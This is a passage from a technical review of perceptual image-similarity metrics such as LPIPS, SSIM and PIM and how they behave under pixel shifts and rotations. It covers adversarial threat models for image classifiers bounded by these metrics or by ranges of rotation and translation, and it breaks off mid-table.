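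Some of the angles are also poorly resolved. The thresholds on TID2013 lie between 0.09° and 0.11°, around the first step that Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tried, and PIM's threshold of 10.7° on MNIST is beyond the last step. But these problems are too small to explain the gap between the metrics and people on ImageNet. Even at the top of each metric's range and the bottom of the human range, PIM is three times as sensitive as people, and the other metrics are at least six times as sensitive.

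### Shifts of a few pixels

In one example from *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) asked people which of two distorted versions of a picture was more similar to the original. When they shifted both versions by one pixel and asked again, nobody changed their answer, but the rankings from LPIPS and MS-SSIM (a version of SSIM that works at several scales) both reversed.

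The example isn't typical. Ghildyal and Liu repeated the test on BAPPS, a large collection of picture triplets in which people judged which of two distorted versions was closer to the original. The table shows how often each metric agreed with people on unshifted pictures, and how often a shift reversed its choice. The pictures were 256 pixels wide.

| Metric | Agreement with people | Reversed by 1 pixel | Reversed by 3 pixels |
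|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm | 62.9% | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| SSIM | 61.4% | 3.2% | 13.7% |
| MS-SSIM | 62.5% | 2.2% | 10.7% |
| DISTS | 68.8% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| LPIPS | 68.6% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| PIM, simplest version | 67.5% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

A one-pixel shift reversed fewer than 4% of the choices for every metric in the table. On images shrunk to 64 pixels, where one pixel is a larger part of the width, the shift reversed 6.8% of the choices for LPIPS and 13.1% for SSIM.

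These rates are weak evidence of whether a metric could define a threat model, because a threat model depends on the size of the distance. Both distorted versions shift by the same amount, so both distances may grow a lot without changing which is smaller.

#### Whether people miss the shift

Ghildyal and Liu describe the one-pixel shift as imperceptible, and they tested this. Thirty people judged whether two patches 256 pixels wide, shown side by side, were the same. The share of answers that reported a difference was

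- 7% when the patches were identical,
- 19% for a shift of 1 pixel,
- 44% for 2 pixels,
- 65% for 4 pixels, and
- 82% for 8 pixels.

People usually miss a one-pixel shift. They noticed a shift of between 2 and 3 pixels, about 1% of the width, half the time. The threshold of 0.23° is higher, at about 3.2% of the width, or 8 pixels here. Part of the difference may come from the task, which was easier than forced choice. The sharp frame may also have helped people notice shifts, because a shift changes what the frame cuts off. If the 1% figure is right and the photographs took up the same visual angle, RMSE and SSIM are only about twice as sensitive to shifts as people, rather than six or seven times.

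Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a similar test on BAPPS pictures 64 pixels wide, shifting the reference by 1 to 5 pixels. At 2 pixels, MS-SSIM's agreement with people about which version was closer to the reference fell by more than 7 percentage points, while LPIPS and PIM lost almost nothing. On a second part of BAPPS, which records whether people judged two pictures to be the same, MS-SSIM's score fell by almost 12 points with a 1-pixel shift and by 18 with a 2-pixel shift. At 2 pixels, LPIPS lost 7 points without its fitted weights and 3 with them, and PIM lost less than 1.

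Bhardwaj and colleagues did not ask people about the shifted pictures, but assumed that their answers would stay the same because the shifts were so small. That is reasonable when people judge which version is closer, but doubtful when they judge whether two pictures are the same. A 2-pixel shift in a picture 64 pixels wide is the same fraction of the width as an 8-pixel shift in one 256 pixels wide, which people detected in 82% of answers in Ghildyal and Liu's study. People see BAPPS pairs only briefly and might miss more shifts, but PIM could be stable partly because it is insensitive to a change that people would see.

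### Comparing features without their positions

If matching positions cause the problem, a metric could ignore them. Sjögren, Pihlgren and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tried two ways of doing so. One compares only the average of each feature map. The other sorts the values in each map from largest to smallest and compares the sorted lists:

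$$D_{\text{mean}}=\sum_l\frac{1}{C_l}\sum_c f\big(\overline{F_{lc}(x)}-\overline{F_{lc}(y)}\big)\qquad D_{\text{sort}}=\sum_l\frac{1}{C_l}\sum_c f\big(F_{lc}(x)^{\downarrow}-F_{lc}(y)^{\downarrow}\big)$$

Here F_lc is the whole map for feature c of layer l, C_l is the number of maps in the layer, f is a norm, the bar means an average and the arrow means sorting. The rows 0, 0, 5, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 5, 1, 0 both average 1 and both sort to 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, so both distances are zero.

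Sjögren and colleagues tested the metrics on handmade pictures. A metric passed if it placed the altered picture closer to the original than all seven unrelated pictures, which were six plain colours and one image of random noise. The researchers also made "colour stain" pairs by keeping a small detailed region, changing the colour of the plain background and sometimes adding blotches. For these, the metric had to place the stained picture closer to the original than a picture with the original background but a different detail. The counts below are totals across three networks.

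| How the metric compares features | Rotated | Shifted | Colour stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching positions | 37 of 90 | 0 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Averages | 87 of 90 | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Sorted values | 88 of 90 | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Matching positions plus sorted values | 62 of 90 | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

Without the scaling step that LPIPS uses, comparing features at matching positions did worse on rotations than comparing raw pixels, which passed 17 of 30. With scaling, this method did almost as well as the others on rotations but still failed every shift, and all the methods became poor at colour stains.

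Ignoring position did not reduce agreement with human judgments on BAPPS. Comparing average features agreed with those judgments 69.2% to 69.6% of the time, depending on the network, while comparing features position by position agreed 67.0% to 68.9% of the time.

The high scores on rotation are less useful for a threat model than they seem, because the test turned pictures by 22.5° to 90°, and one by 180°, and counted a small distance as a success at every angle. A metric that passes at 180° may also put a 6 close to a 9. A metric that ignores position also can't distinguish a shift of 1 pixel from a shift of 20. Sjögren and colleagues acknowledge that people would consider the image with the smaller shift more similar to the original, so they also tried adding the position-ignoring distance to one that compares matching positions. The sum mostly behaved like the matching-position distance.

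### Repairs and what they cost

Ghildyal and Liu still compared features at matching positions, but made the features less sensitive to small shifts. Classification networks shrink their feature maps, often by keeping every second value. If the row 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 keeps its first, third and fifth values, it becomes 0, 4, 0. After a shift of one place to the right, the same rule gives 0, 0, 0, and the feature is lost. Engineers call this aliasing. Blurring the row before shrinking it reduces the problem. If each value becomes a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour, the two shortened rows are 0, 2, 0 and 0, 1, 1, which still differ but both retain the feature.

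They built this blur into LPIPS and also made its first layer keep every value. After retraining, a one-pixel shift reversed 0.57% of its choices, compared with 2.87% for a version retrained without the changes. Agreement with people dropped only from 70.65% to 70.48%. The network needs more computation because its maps stay larger. The repair targets shifts of 1 to 3 pixels in pictures 256 pixels wide, but rotating such a picture by 3.6°, the human threshold, moves its edges by 8 pixels.

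E-LPIPS, by Kettunen and colleagues, averages over random transformations, but the averaging did not help in this test. A one-pixel shift reversed 5.8% of E-LPIPS's choices, about twice the rate for LPIPS. This is probably because E-LPIPS transforms both pictures together, which leaves them as misaligned as before.

*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* averages feature maps over all positions inside the network and builds new versions of LPIPS from the result. One of them has a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings on KADID-10k, another database of distorted pictures, compared with 0.75 for an unmodified version with the same retraining.

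The new versions do worse when the distance is measured directly from the original to each shifted copy, as it would be in a threat model. With every curve scaled to a maximum of 1, the unmodified version differs from RAID's human curves for shifts by 0.09 on average, and the two new ones by 0.23 and 0.28. A flat curve would differ by about 0.4. People see a steadily growing difference as a picture moves further, but averaging over positions leaves little of that difference to measure. The close match to RAID that the paper emphasizes comes from its summed step-by-step distances. Averaging doesn't help with rotation either. In separate classification tests, every version of the network steadily lost accuracy as pictures were rotated from 0° to 20°.

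*Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* builds in human tolerance by training a network on pictures that have been rotated, shifted, enlarged or recoloured by up to a just-noticeable amount. For each original, the network predicts a normal distribution, made up of an average picture and a pattern of likely deviations from it. The score is a weighted sum of log-probabilities, so it falls with the square of the deviation. But for any fixed original, the pictures that score above a given cutoff form a convex set, so they include double exposures, as the Wasserstein ball does. This does little harm for barely visible shifts, but it rules out using SUSS for rotations of 30°.

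The latest metrics still depend on the pictures being aligned. Saini and colleagues' JLD, from October 2026, compares 14 × 14 pixel patches and gives more weight to the features that most affect the network's output. It agreed with human ratings better than LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim across four databases. But a 3.6° rotation moves the edges of a 512-pixel-wide photograph by 16 pixels, more than the width of a patch, so JLD would compare patches that show different content there. DreamSim adapts a network to human judgements about sets of three pictures. How it responds to small rotations is an open question.

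### A distance that passes the rotation test

The failure on rotation comes from the way present metrics work and isn't inevitable for any distance. The best-alignment distance with a penalty for turning needed a value for λ, the amount of pixel difference that counts as equal to one degree. The human thresholds supply one. People can just see a pixel difference of 0.020 in RMSE and a rotation of 3.6°, so λ = 0.020/3.6, or about 0.0056 per degree. With RMSE in place of the ℓ2 norm, the distance is

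$$D(x,y)=\min_\theta\big(\text{RMSE}(T_\theta x,\,y)+0.0056\,|\theta|\big)$$

Rotating a detailed photograph back into alignment adds much less to the distance than leaving it misaligned, so the distance reaches 0.020 at a rotation of 3.6°, as it does for people. Uncertainty in either threshold carries over to this distance. The distance covers only rotation, and each further kind of movement would need its own penalty and a longer search for the best alignment. Fixed penalties don't account for the picture's content or the viewing distance.

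This distance works for deciding whether two pictures are indistinguishable, but a threat model that allows 30° rotations needs a larger bound. With the same λ, ε would have to be 30 × 0.0056, or 0.167. The ball would then also include pictures whose pixels typically change by 43 brightness levels. On CIFAR-10 this is an ℓ2 distance of 9.2, well above the distance of 6 at which people in Sharif and colleagues' experiment misnamed 43% of the pictures designed to mislead them. At eight times the detection threshold, people can still name a rotated object, but they can't always name one whose pixels have changed in other ways.

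A penalty that grows more slowly at larger angles, for example 0.020 at 3.6° and 0.03 at 30°, would avoid this, and the distance would still obey the triangle inequality. But in RAID the perceived difference grows almost linearly with the angle, at least up to 18°, so a penalty that flattens out would not match it. A distance fitted to how similar pictures look would therefore need a different penalty from one fitted to whether their label stays the same.

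## Attacks bounded by a perceptual metric

The best case for limiting an attacker with a perceptual metric comes from Laidlaw and colleagues. They could not compute their "true perceptual distance" d\*, so they replaced it with LPIPS. In their *neural perceptual threat model*, the attacker may submit any image x′ that satisfies

$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

Here φ(x) is the list of all the network features that LPIPS compares, after scaling.

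This version of LPIPS leaves out the weights fitted to human judgements and takes a square root at the end. The square root makes d a straight-line distance between two lists of features, so d obeys the triangle inequality. The square root also means values of ε aren't comparable with other LPIPS scores, such as the 0.017 that matched the human detection threshold.

The bound is easier to interpret as a similarity between features. The features at each position have a combined length of 1, so the squared difference between two sets of them is 2 − 2 cos α, where α is the angle between them. Laidlaw and colleagues mostly use AlexNet, an early image network, and compare five of its layers. Adding up the five layers gives

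$$d^2=10\,(1-\bar c)$$

where c̄ is the cosine averaged over positions and layers. A bound of 0.5 therefore requires an average cosine of at least 0.975, and a bound of 1 requires at least 0.9. These features are never negative, so the cosine can't fall below 0 and d can't exceed √10, or about 3.2.

### Two ways to search the allowed set

Like the Wasserstein attack, the usual attack within a norm ball alternates between a step that raises the classifier's error and a projection to the nearest image in the ball. For an ℓ∞ ball, the projection clips each pixel's change to ε. For an ℓ2 ball, it scales down the whole change. Both the step and the projection are harder with LPIPS.

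Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) is the first of two attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues developed. Let g be the gradient of the error, and let J be the matrix that gives each feature's response to a small change in each pixel. The best step of LPIPS size η maximizes g·δ subject to ‖Jδ‖ ≤ η, and the solution is

$$\delta=\eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1}g}{\|J(J^\top J)^{-1}g\|_2}$$

If two pixels in an image affect the error equally, but the features respond ten times as strongly to the first, a step with η = 1 changes the first pixel by about 0.01 and the second by about 1. The attack therefore mostly changes the pixel that has less effect on LPIPS. For a real image, the matrix JᵀJ is too large to invert, since it has a row and a column for every pixel value. PPGD instead approximates the solution with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which only requires multiplying the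 matrix by vectors.

Projection is difficult because no formula gives the nearest image with d ≤ ε. The boundary of the set depends on a neural network, and the set isn't convex, so a straight line from an outside image to the original may enter the set, leave it and enter it again. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two approximations:

- Bisection shrinks the change along the straight line to the original, halving the interval of possible scales ten times until d is just under ε.
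- Newton's method treats d as linear near the current image and moves along its gradient until d falls below ε, which usually takes two or three steps.

One defended classifier kept 45.2% accuracy against PPGD when the projection used bisection and 28.7% when it used Newton's method, so a poor projection can make a classifier look much more robust than it is. But bisection gave the stronger attack when the distance came from the attacked classifier's own features instead of AlexNet's.

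The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) mostly avoids projection by using a penalty. It maximizes

$$L(x')-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big)$$

where L is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows with the distance beyond it. The search starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten, up to 100, when the result lies outside the bound. It projects only at the end, if the image is still outside. LPA was much stronger than PPGD, leaving the same classifier with 2.4% accuracy at ε = 0.5.

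### How often people noticed the attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS matches what people notice. They altered ImageNet photographs using seven attacks, each at three strengths. Online participants saw the original and the altered copy in random order, each for one second, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second. They then said whether the two images were the same or different. Participants gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs.

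The table shows how often participants answered "different". When the pictures were identical, they did so 4.1% of the time.

| Attack | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (2, 4 and 8 brightness levels) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| ℓ2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG (changes to compressed image data) | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| stAdv (smooth warps) | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv (new colours) | 14% | 42% | 75% |
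| PPGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

People noticed ℓ∞ changes of 8 levels, the usual CIFAR-10 limit, in 39% of these larger photographs. This is further evidence against calling changes of that size imperceptible.

For each attack and strength, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of "different" answers. The correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet features, and even a network with random weights did better than the ℓ2 norm. They conclude that their threat model closely matches the set of changes people can't see.

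The correlation is impressive for such varied attacks, but it is between averages for only 21 combinations of attack and strength, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice the attack in a single image. The two attacks bounded by LPIPS also differ a lot at the same bound. At 0.5, people noticed 27% of the LPA images but only 9% of the PPGD images.

A second limitation is that all seven attacks are designed to fool a classifier, not to find the image in the LPIPS ball that looks most different to a person. The study shows that the changes in typical attacked images in the ball are hard to notice, but it does not rule out that the ball also contains images that look nothing like the original.

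### Training with the metric

*Perceptual adversarial training* trains a classifier on images generated by a faster version of LPA, in the hope that it will also withstand attacks not used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet category. Their main measure is accuracy against the *union* of five attacks, which are all those in the table above except PPGD and LPA, at the medium bounds. An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under each of the five attacks, applied separately.

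| Training | Unaltered pictures | stAdv | Union of five attacks | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 81.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 75.3% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| stAdv | 77.1% | 65.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| LPIPS, classifier's own features | 72.6% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet features | 75.7% | 39.0% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

Perceptual training raised the union accuracy to 32.5%, although the classifier had not trained on any of the five attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by noting that attacks that are about equally visible have similar LPIPS distances but very different ℓp norms, so an ℓp ball would have to be very large to cover them all.

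The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the union had four attacks. Training on whichever of the four was worst for each picture gave 21.4% accuracy against the union, compared with 21.9% for perceptual training using LPIPS with the classifier's own features and 27.8% using AlexNet's. The AlexNet version was less accurate on unaltered pictures, at 71.6% compared with 84.0% for training on the worst attack. However, perceptual training took a quarter of the time and did not need a list of attacks.

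The results also depend heavily on the size of the image changes used in training. The fast attack has no projection, so some of its images lie outside the nominal bound. Adding a projection cut the union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21.9% to 5.8%. Reducing the bound from 0.5 to 0.4 without projection similarly cut it to 4.9%.

### Small warps and large rotations

The only attack in the union that moves image content is stAdv, which bends a picture smoothly. At the strength used on ImageNet-100, people noticed only 17% of its changes. Laidlaw and colleagues don't test rotations or shifts in their main experiments or appendices. In one appendix they test 15 random corruptions, grouped as noise, blur, weather and digital effects.

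They do argue that the LPIPS ball nearly contains spatial attacks, because nearly every picture vulnerable to stAdv was also vulnerable to LPA. But LPA succeeds on almost every picture, so this overlap would occur whether or not the warped images lie inside the ball. Showing containment would require measuring the LPIPS distances of the warped images.

Jordan and colleagues provide better evidence on whether robustness to warps carries over to rotations. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on different attacks and tested each network against rotations of up to 7.5° combined with shifts of up to 3.2 pixels.

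| Training | Unaltered pictures | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 56.0% |
| ℓ∞ noise | 81.3% | 58.9% |
| Warps of up to 1.6 pixels | 83.6% | 71.4% |
| ℓ∞ noise and warps | 82.1% | 64.0% |
| ℓ∞ noise, rotations and shifts | 83.5% | 70.3% |

Training on warps helped considerably against rotations, even though a 7.5° rotation moves the corner pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 2.2 pixels horizontally or vertically, more than the 1.6 allowed in training. A 30° rotation moves them by up to 9.8 pixels, so the result may not hold at that angle. Jordan and colleagues also searched for the worst rotation by following gradients, which can miss it. Still, perceptual training might give some protection against modest rotations, since it improves accuracy under stAdv.

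A 30° rotation lies outside the perceptual threat model because Laidlaw and colleagues want to cover changes that people can't see, and 30° is about eight times the detection threshold. Their success with LPIPS supports using a metric to define indistinguishable images, but it provides little evidence on whether a metric could define images that are merely alike or that keep the same label.

### Attacks on the metric

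LPIPS depends on a neural network, so an attacker can fool it much as they would a classifier. Using 30 photographs, Kettunen and colleagues showed that an attack can raise the LPIPS distance between images that look alike or lower it between images that look different.

In their first attack, they added slight noise to a photograph and used the noisy copy's LPIPS distance from the original as the bound. They then searched within that bound for the image closest in ℓ2 to an unrelated photograph. With two versions of LPIPS, the resulting images were on average 15 to 16 times as far from the original in ℓ2 as the noisy copy was. The paper calls them "wildly different" from the original, but supports this with example pictures rather than a test with people.

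The second attack kept the image close to the original in ℓ2 distance while maximizing the LPIPS distance between them. For the version of LPIPS based on VGG, another image network, the LPIPS distance reached 3.1 times the average between two different photographs in the set.

These failures affect a threat model differently. If the bound includes an image that looks very different from the original, training makes the classifier ignore a difference that may matter. The defence may not cover an attack that people wouldn't notice if the bound excludes harmless changes.

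Kettunen and colleagues traced both problems to how unevenly LPIPS responds to small pixel changes. Near a given image, squared LPIPS distance grows with the square of the change, at a rate that depends on the direction. On average, the fastest rate was about 112 million times the slowest. The square root of that ratio is over 10,000, so a change in the least sensitive direction can be that many times as large as one in the most sensitive direction and give the same distance. PPGD's step uses the same unevenness by making larger changes to pixels that barely affect the features.

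#### Reversing a metric's choice

In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested many more metrics. They used 12,227 image triplets from BAPPS in which all human raters agreed on which of two distorted versions was closer to the reference. They then altered the closer version to make the metric rate the other as closer. The table gives the share of originally correct choices that they reversed.

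| Metric | Small changes to all pixels | Change to one pixel | Warps made to fool LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm | 24% | 43% | 4% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% | 4% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 78% | 82% | – |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% | 6% |
| E-LPIPS | – | – | 21% |
| PIM, simplest version | – | – | 31% |
| Shift-tolerant LPIPS | – | – | 4% |

The changes to all pixels were at most 3.8 brightness levels out of 255. For the last column, Ghildyal and Liu used stAdv to attack LPIPS, then tested the other metrics on the successful images without adjusting the images. PIM did worst even though shifts of one or two pixels had almost no effect on it, so robustness to shifting a whole picture evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to bending it.

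Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that people would miss these changes. That seems reasonable for the small pixel changes and the warps, because they discarded warped images with visible or doubtful differences. A single altered pixel may be easier to spot in pictures only 64 pixels wide. All their attacks make the metric rate a similar picture as less similar, so they don't test whether it can be made to rate a very different picture as similar.

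#### More robust metrics

Kettunen and colleagues' remedy is E-LPIPS, which applies random shifts, flips, colour changes, reductions in size and other transformations, so that an attacker has to find a change that fools the metric under all of them. In the first attack, this reduced the attacked image's distance from the original from 16 times the noisy copy's distance to 3 times. Without the colour changes, reductions in size and random switching-off of features, it was still about 11 times, so the remedy needs a wide mixture of transformations. The protection is only partial, since warps that Ghildyal and Liu made against ordinary LPIPS reversed 21% of E-LPIPS's choices.

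Later work makes the network itself more robust. R-LPIPS, from 2023, trains LPIPS on adversarial examples. LipSim, from the same year, uses a network whose output can't change by more than its input, and work from 2025 builds metrics from adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. The guarantee behind LipSim's kind of network is

$$\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2$$

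so a small pixel change can't produce a large feature distance. The inequality doesn't prevent the opposite error, because a network that gave every picture the same features would also satisfy it. It is also of little use for rotations. The rotated dog and horse that Sharif and colleagues measured were at least 15.8 from their originals in ℓ2, so the inequality allows their feature distances to be large. R-LPIPS and the CLIP metrics likewise concentrate on small pixel changes.

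### Whether a wider bound would work

One could try to include 30° rotations by raising ε. Nobody seems to have measured and published how large an LPIPS bound this would take, but the way LPIPS compares positions suggests a very large one.

A rotation by 30° moves a point at distance r from the centre by 0.52r. AlexNet's coarsest feature maps have one position for every 16 pixels, so content more than 31 pixels from the centre moves by more than one position. This affects 94% of the area of a photograph 224 pixels wide, so LPIPS compares most parts of the original with different content, much as it would for two unrelated photographs. Even near the centre, features that respond to vertical edges will respond differently once those edges lean. Only plain or evenly textured areas, such as sky or grass, would match well.

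There is little room to raise the bound ε, at least on CIFAR-10. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the attacked images in their CIFAR-10 tests had an average AlexNet distance of 1.13, over a third of the maximum of 3.2. If a rotated dog is about as far from the original as a picture of another animal in the same place, any ε that allows the rotated dog also allows the other animal.

Kettunen and colleagues' first attack also suggests that a bound wide enough for 30° rotations would allow changes of label. The attack produced images that look very different but stay within a bound set by slight noise, so the wider bound needed for rotations must admit them too. The conclusion is likely but unproven, because Kettunen and colleagues used different versions of LPIPS from Laidlaw and colleagues and did not ask people to name the images.

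### Perceptual scores as attack budgets

Several attacks use SSIM or LPIPS to keep their changes small without treating the score as a complete definition of similarity. Jordan and colleagues, who were early to do so, combined added noise with warps and proved that the two together can produce images that neither can produce alone.

Suppose noise may change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels and a warp may move it by up to half a pixel in each direction. In a smooth area, where neighbouring pixels differ by less than 8 levels, noise can change a pixel by 8 but the warp can't. Beside an edge with a jump of more than 16 levels, the warp can change a pixel by more than 8, which exceeds the noise limit. Producing both changes in one image therefore requires both attacks.

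Combining noise with warps also made the attack stronger for the same perceptual score. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on both together, noise of up to 8 levels reduced accuracy to 36.1%. Adding warps of up to 0.4 pixels reduced it to 22.8%, while the average LPIPS distance fell by 7% and the SSIM difference by 13%. Jordan and colleagues also searched directly for the successful attack with the smallest LPIPS distance. Allowing warps as well as noise made that distance about a third smaller. The SSIM difference fell by a similar amount even though the search did not use SSIM, so the gain was not specific to LPIPS. They did not ask people to compare the images.

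This also limits what we can conclude from accuracy against a union of attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues measured their 32.5% accuracy with attacks used one at a time, and an attacker who combined noise with a warp could probably lower it.

#### Budgets that leave little room for movement

More recent attacks have used perceptual scores without moving the picture. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) blends the outputs of ten pixel attacks and adjusts the blend to lower the classifier's confidence while keeping SSIM high. Against one defended CIFAR-100 network, DASH succeeded on 99.8% of pictures with an SSIM of 0.94, compared with 79.1% and 0.83 for AdvAD, an earlier perceptual attack. DASH does not clip images to a strict perceptual limit, but Laidlaw and colleagues' bisection does, and it always finds an allowed image because the original is inside the bound. Nafi and colleagues say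 that strictly clipping an image to an SSIM or LPIPS limit is impossible, which is true only in the sense that there is no one-step formula like the one for ℓ∞.

The attack in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2020) changes colours and also applies an affine transformation, which can rotate, shift, stretch or slant the picture. One version penalises low SSIM, and another repeatedly steps back until SSIM exceeds a chosen threshold. The paper notes that SSIM is "very sensitive to spatial transformation", so the picture must stay close to its starting position to score highly.

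Their measurements show how close. They measure movement by the distance between the transformation matrix and the matrix that leaves the picture alone. For a pure rotation by θ, this distance is

$$2\sqrt2\,\sin(\theta/2)$$

On CIFAR-10, the combined attack used an average distance of 0.0046 and had an SSIM of 0.965. If all of that movement were rotation, it would be about 0.19°. An attack with movement but no colour change used an average distance of 0.141, equivalent to a 5.7° rotation, and had an SSIM of 0.637. A 30° rotation would have a distance of 0.73.

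In some experiments, Chen and colleagues got around this restriction by first mirroring the picture or turning it by 90°, and then searching for small colour changes and movements. The attacks that began with a 90° turn had an SSIM of 0.973 on CIFAR-10. An ordinary photograph turned by 90° would be unlikely to score that high against the upright original, so they presumably compared the final image with the turned copy. In that case, SSIM limited only the small changes made after the turn. They relied on their own judgement that the turn itself preserves the meaning of the picture.

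## Attacks bounded by a range of rotations and translations

Limiting the rotation and translation directly avoids having to fit a 30° rotation within a bound on image distance. Engstrom and colleagues attacked ordinary MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers with rotations of up to 30° and translations of up to roughly 10% of the image's size.

Engstrom and colleagues call this range "relatively small", and in the workshop version they say that it leaves MNIST pictures "not heavily distorted". In both versions they support the limits only with example pictures and don't test them on people, so the 30° limit is their own judgement.

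### Three ways to search the range

The attacker looks for the angle θ and the shifts δu and δv that maximize the classifier's loss L, a number that grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the right label y:

$$\max_{\theta,\,\delta u,\,\delta v}\; L\big(T(x;\delta u,\delta v,\theta),\,y\big)$$

T is the picture after rotation and shifting. Engstrom and colleagues tried three methods.

- Gradient search starts from random values of the three numbers and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
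- Worst-of-10 sampling draws ten random combinations and keeps the one with the highest loss.
- Grid search tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, which makes 775 copies of each picture. The classifier gets credit for a picture only if it labels every copy correctly.

The table gives the accuracy of classifiers with standard training.

| Pictures | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
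|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Even without an attacker, a single random transformation reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by a third. Rotations did more harm than shifts, with accuracy at 24.7% when the grid contained only rotations and 66.2% when it contained only shifts. The classifier labeled about 22% of the pictures correctly under every rotation on the grid but misclassified them under some combination of rotation and shift.

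Ten random draws find far fewer errors than the grid does because, for many pictures, only a few transformations cause an error. If 20% of the allowed transformations cause an error on a picture, ten draws have an 89% chance of including at least one. If only 2% do, the chance is 18%. Engstrom and colleagues found that for most pictures only a small number of grid points caused an error, but for a significant fraction at least 20% did.

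#### Gaps in the grid

Even 775 copies are only a sample of the range. The angles are 2° apart, and the shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on CIFAR-10 and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. A finer grid that includes these points can lower the accuracy but not raise it. For the workshop version, Engstrom and colleagues tested 4,900 copies of each MNIST picture, using 100 angles and shifts in one-pixel steps, and accuracy fell to 0.01%.

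The finer grid doesn't explain the whole difference from the later 26%. The workshop network was also worse on a single random transformation (81.9% against 94.2%), a test that doesn't use the grid. Rowe and colleagues used a different CIFAR-10 network and a coarser grid with 12 angles, and measured 25.9%, compared with the 2.8% measured by Engstrom and colleagues. So two scores for "rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels" are comparable only if the grid and the network match.

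### Why gradient search fails

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an attack using 200 gradient steps did about as well as one randomly chosen rotation and translation. This surprised researchers who knew pixel attacks, where gradient search reliably finds changes close to the worst possible.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift and found many separate peaks, most of them low. Suppose the loss is 0.2 for an upright picture, rises to 1.1 at 8°, falls to 0.1 at 15° and reaches 3.0 at 26°. A search that starts near 0° climbs to 8° and stops, so it misses the 26° rotation that would fool the classifier. On MNIST there were fewer peaks, but the search had no direction to follow in the large flat areas. The angles that fooled the ImageNet classifiers were also scattered across the range, so an angle between two safe angles may not be safe.

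The workshop version suggests that a gradient-based search gets stuck more easily here because it has only three parameters to adjust. When a search can change thousands of pixel values and can't raise the loss in one direction, it can usually raise it in another. Engstrom and colleagues raise the same doubt about ManiFool, which also follows gradients, because nobody knows how close its answers come to those of a full search.

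### Cropping and borders

Rotating or shifting a picture moves part of it out of the frame, so the classifier might fail because some of the object is missing. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by padding the pictures with their black canvas, which keeps the whole original in view. They trained new classifiers on the padded pictures and repeated the grid search.

| Allowed movement | CIFAR-10, cropped | CIFAR-10, black canvas | ImageNet, cropped | ImageNet, black canvas |
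|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 66.2% | 83.4% | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| Rotations | 24.7% | 12.4% | 45.0% | 23.8% |
| Both | 2.8% | 6.6% | 31.4% | 15.4% |

They conclude that cropping isn't the cause, and the numbers for the full attack support this. The result is less clear for shifts alone on CIFAR-10, where the canvas cut the loss of accuracy from 26 percentage points to 8, so cropping may account for most of those failures. On ImageNet the canvas made every attack stronger. The classifiers were also trained on different pictures, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the border.

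### Training against movement

The simplest defence is to rotate and shift each training picture at random within the allowed range. A stronger one is worst-of-10 training, which generates ten random versions of each picture and trains the classifier on the one with the highest loss. This makes training about six times slower. Searching the full grid for the worst case would make it hundreds of times slower.

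A third defence needs no new training. The classifier labels several copies of the picture it receives, each rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%, and outputs the most common label. The table shows accuracy under grid search, with accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures in the last column.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% | 76.0% |
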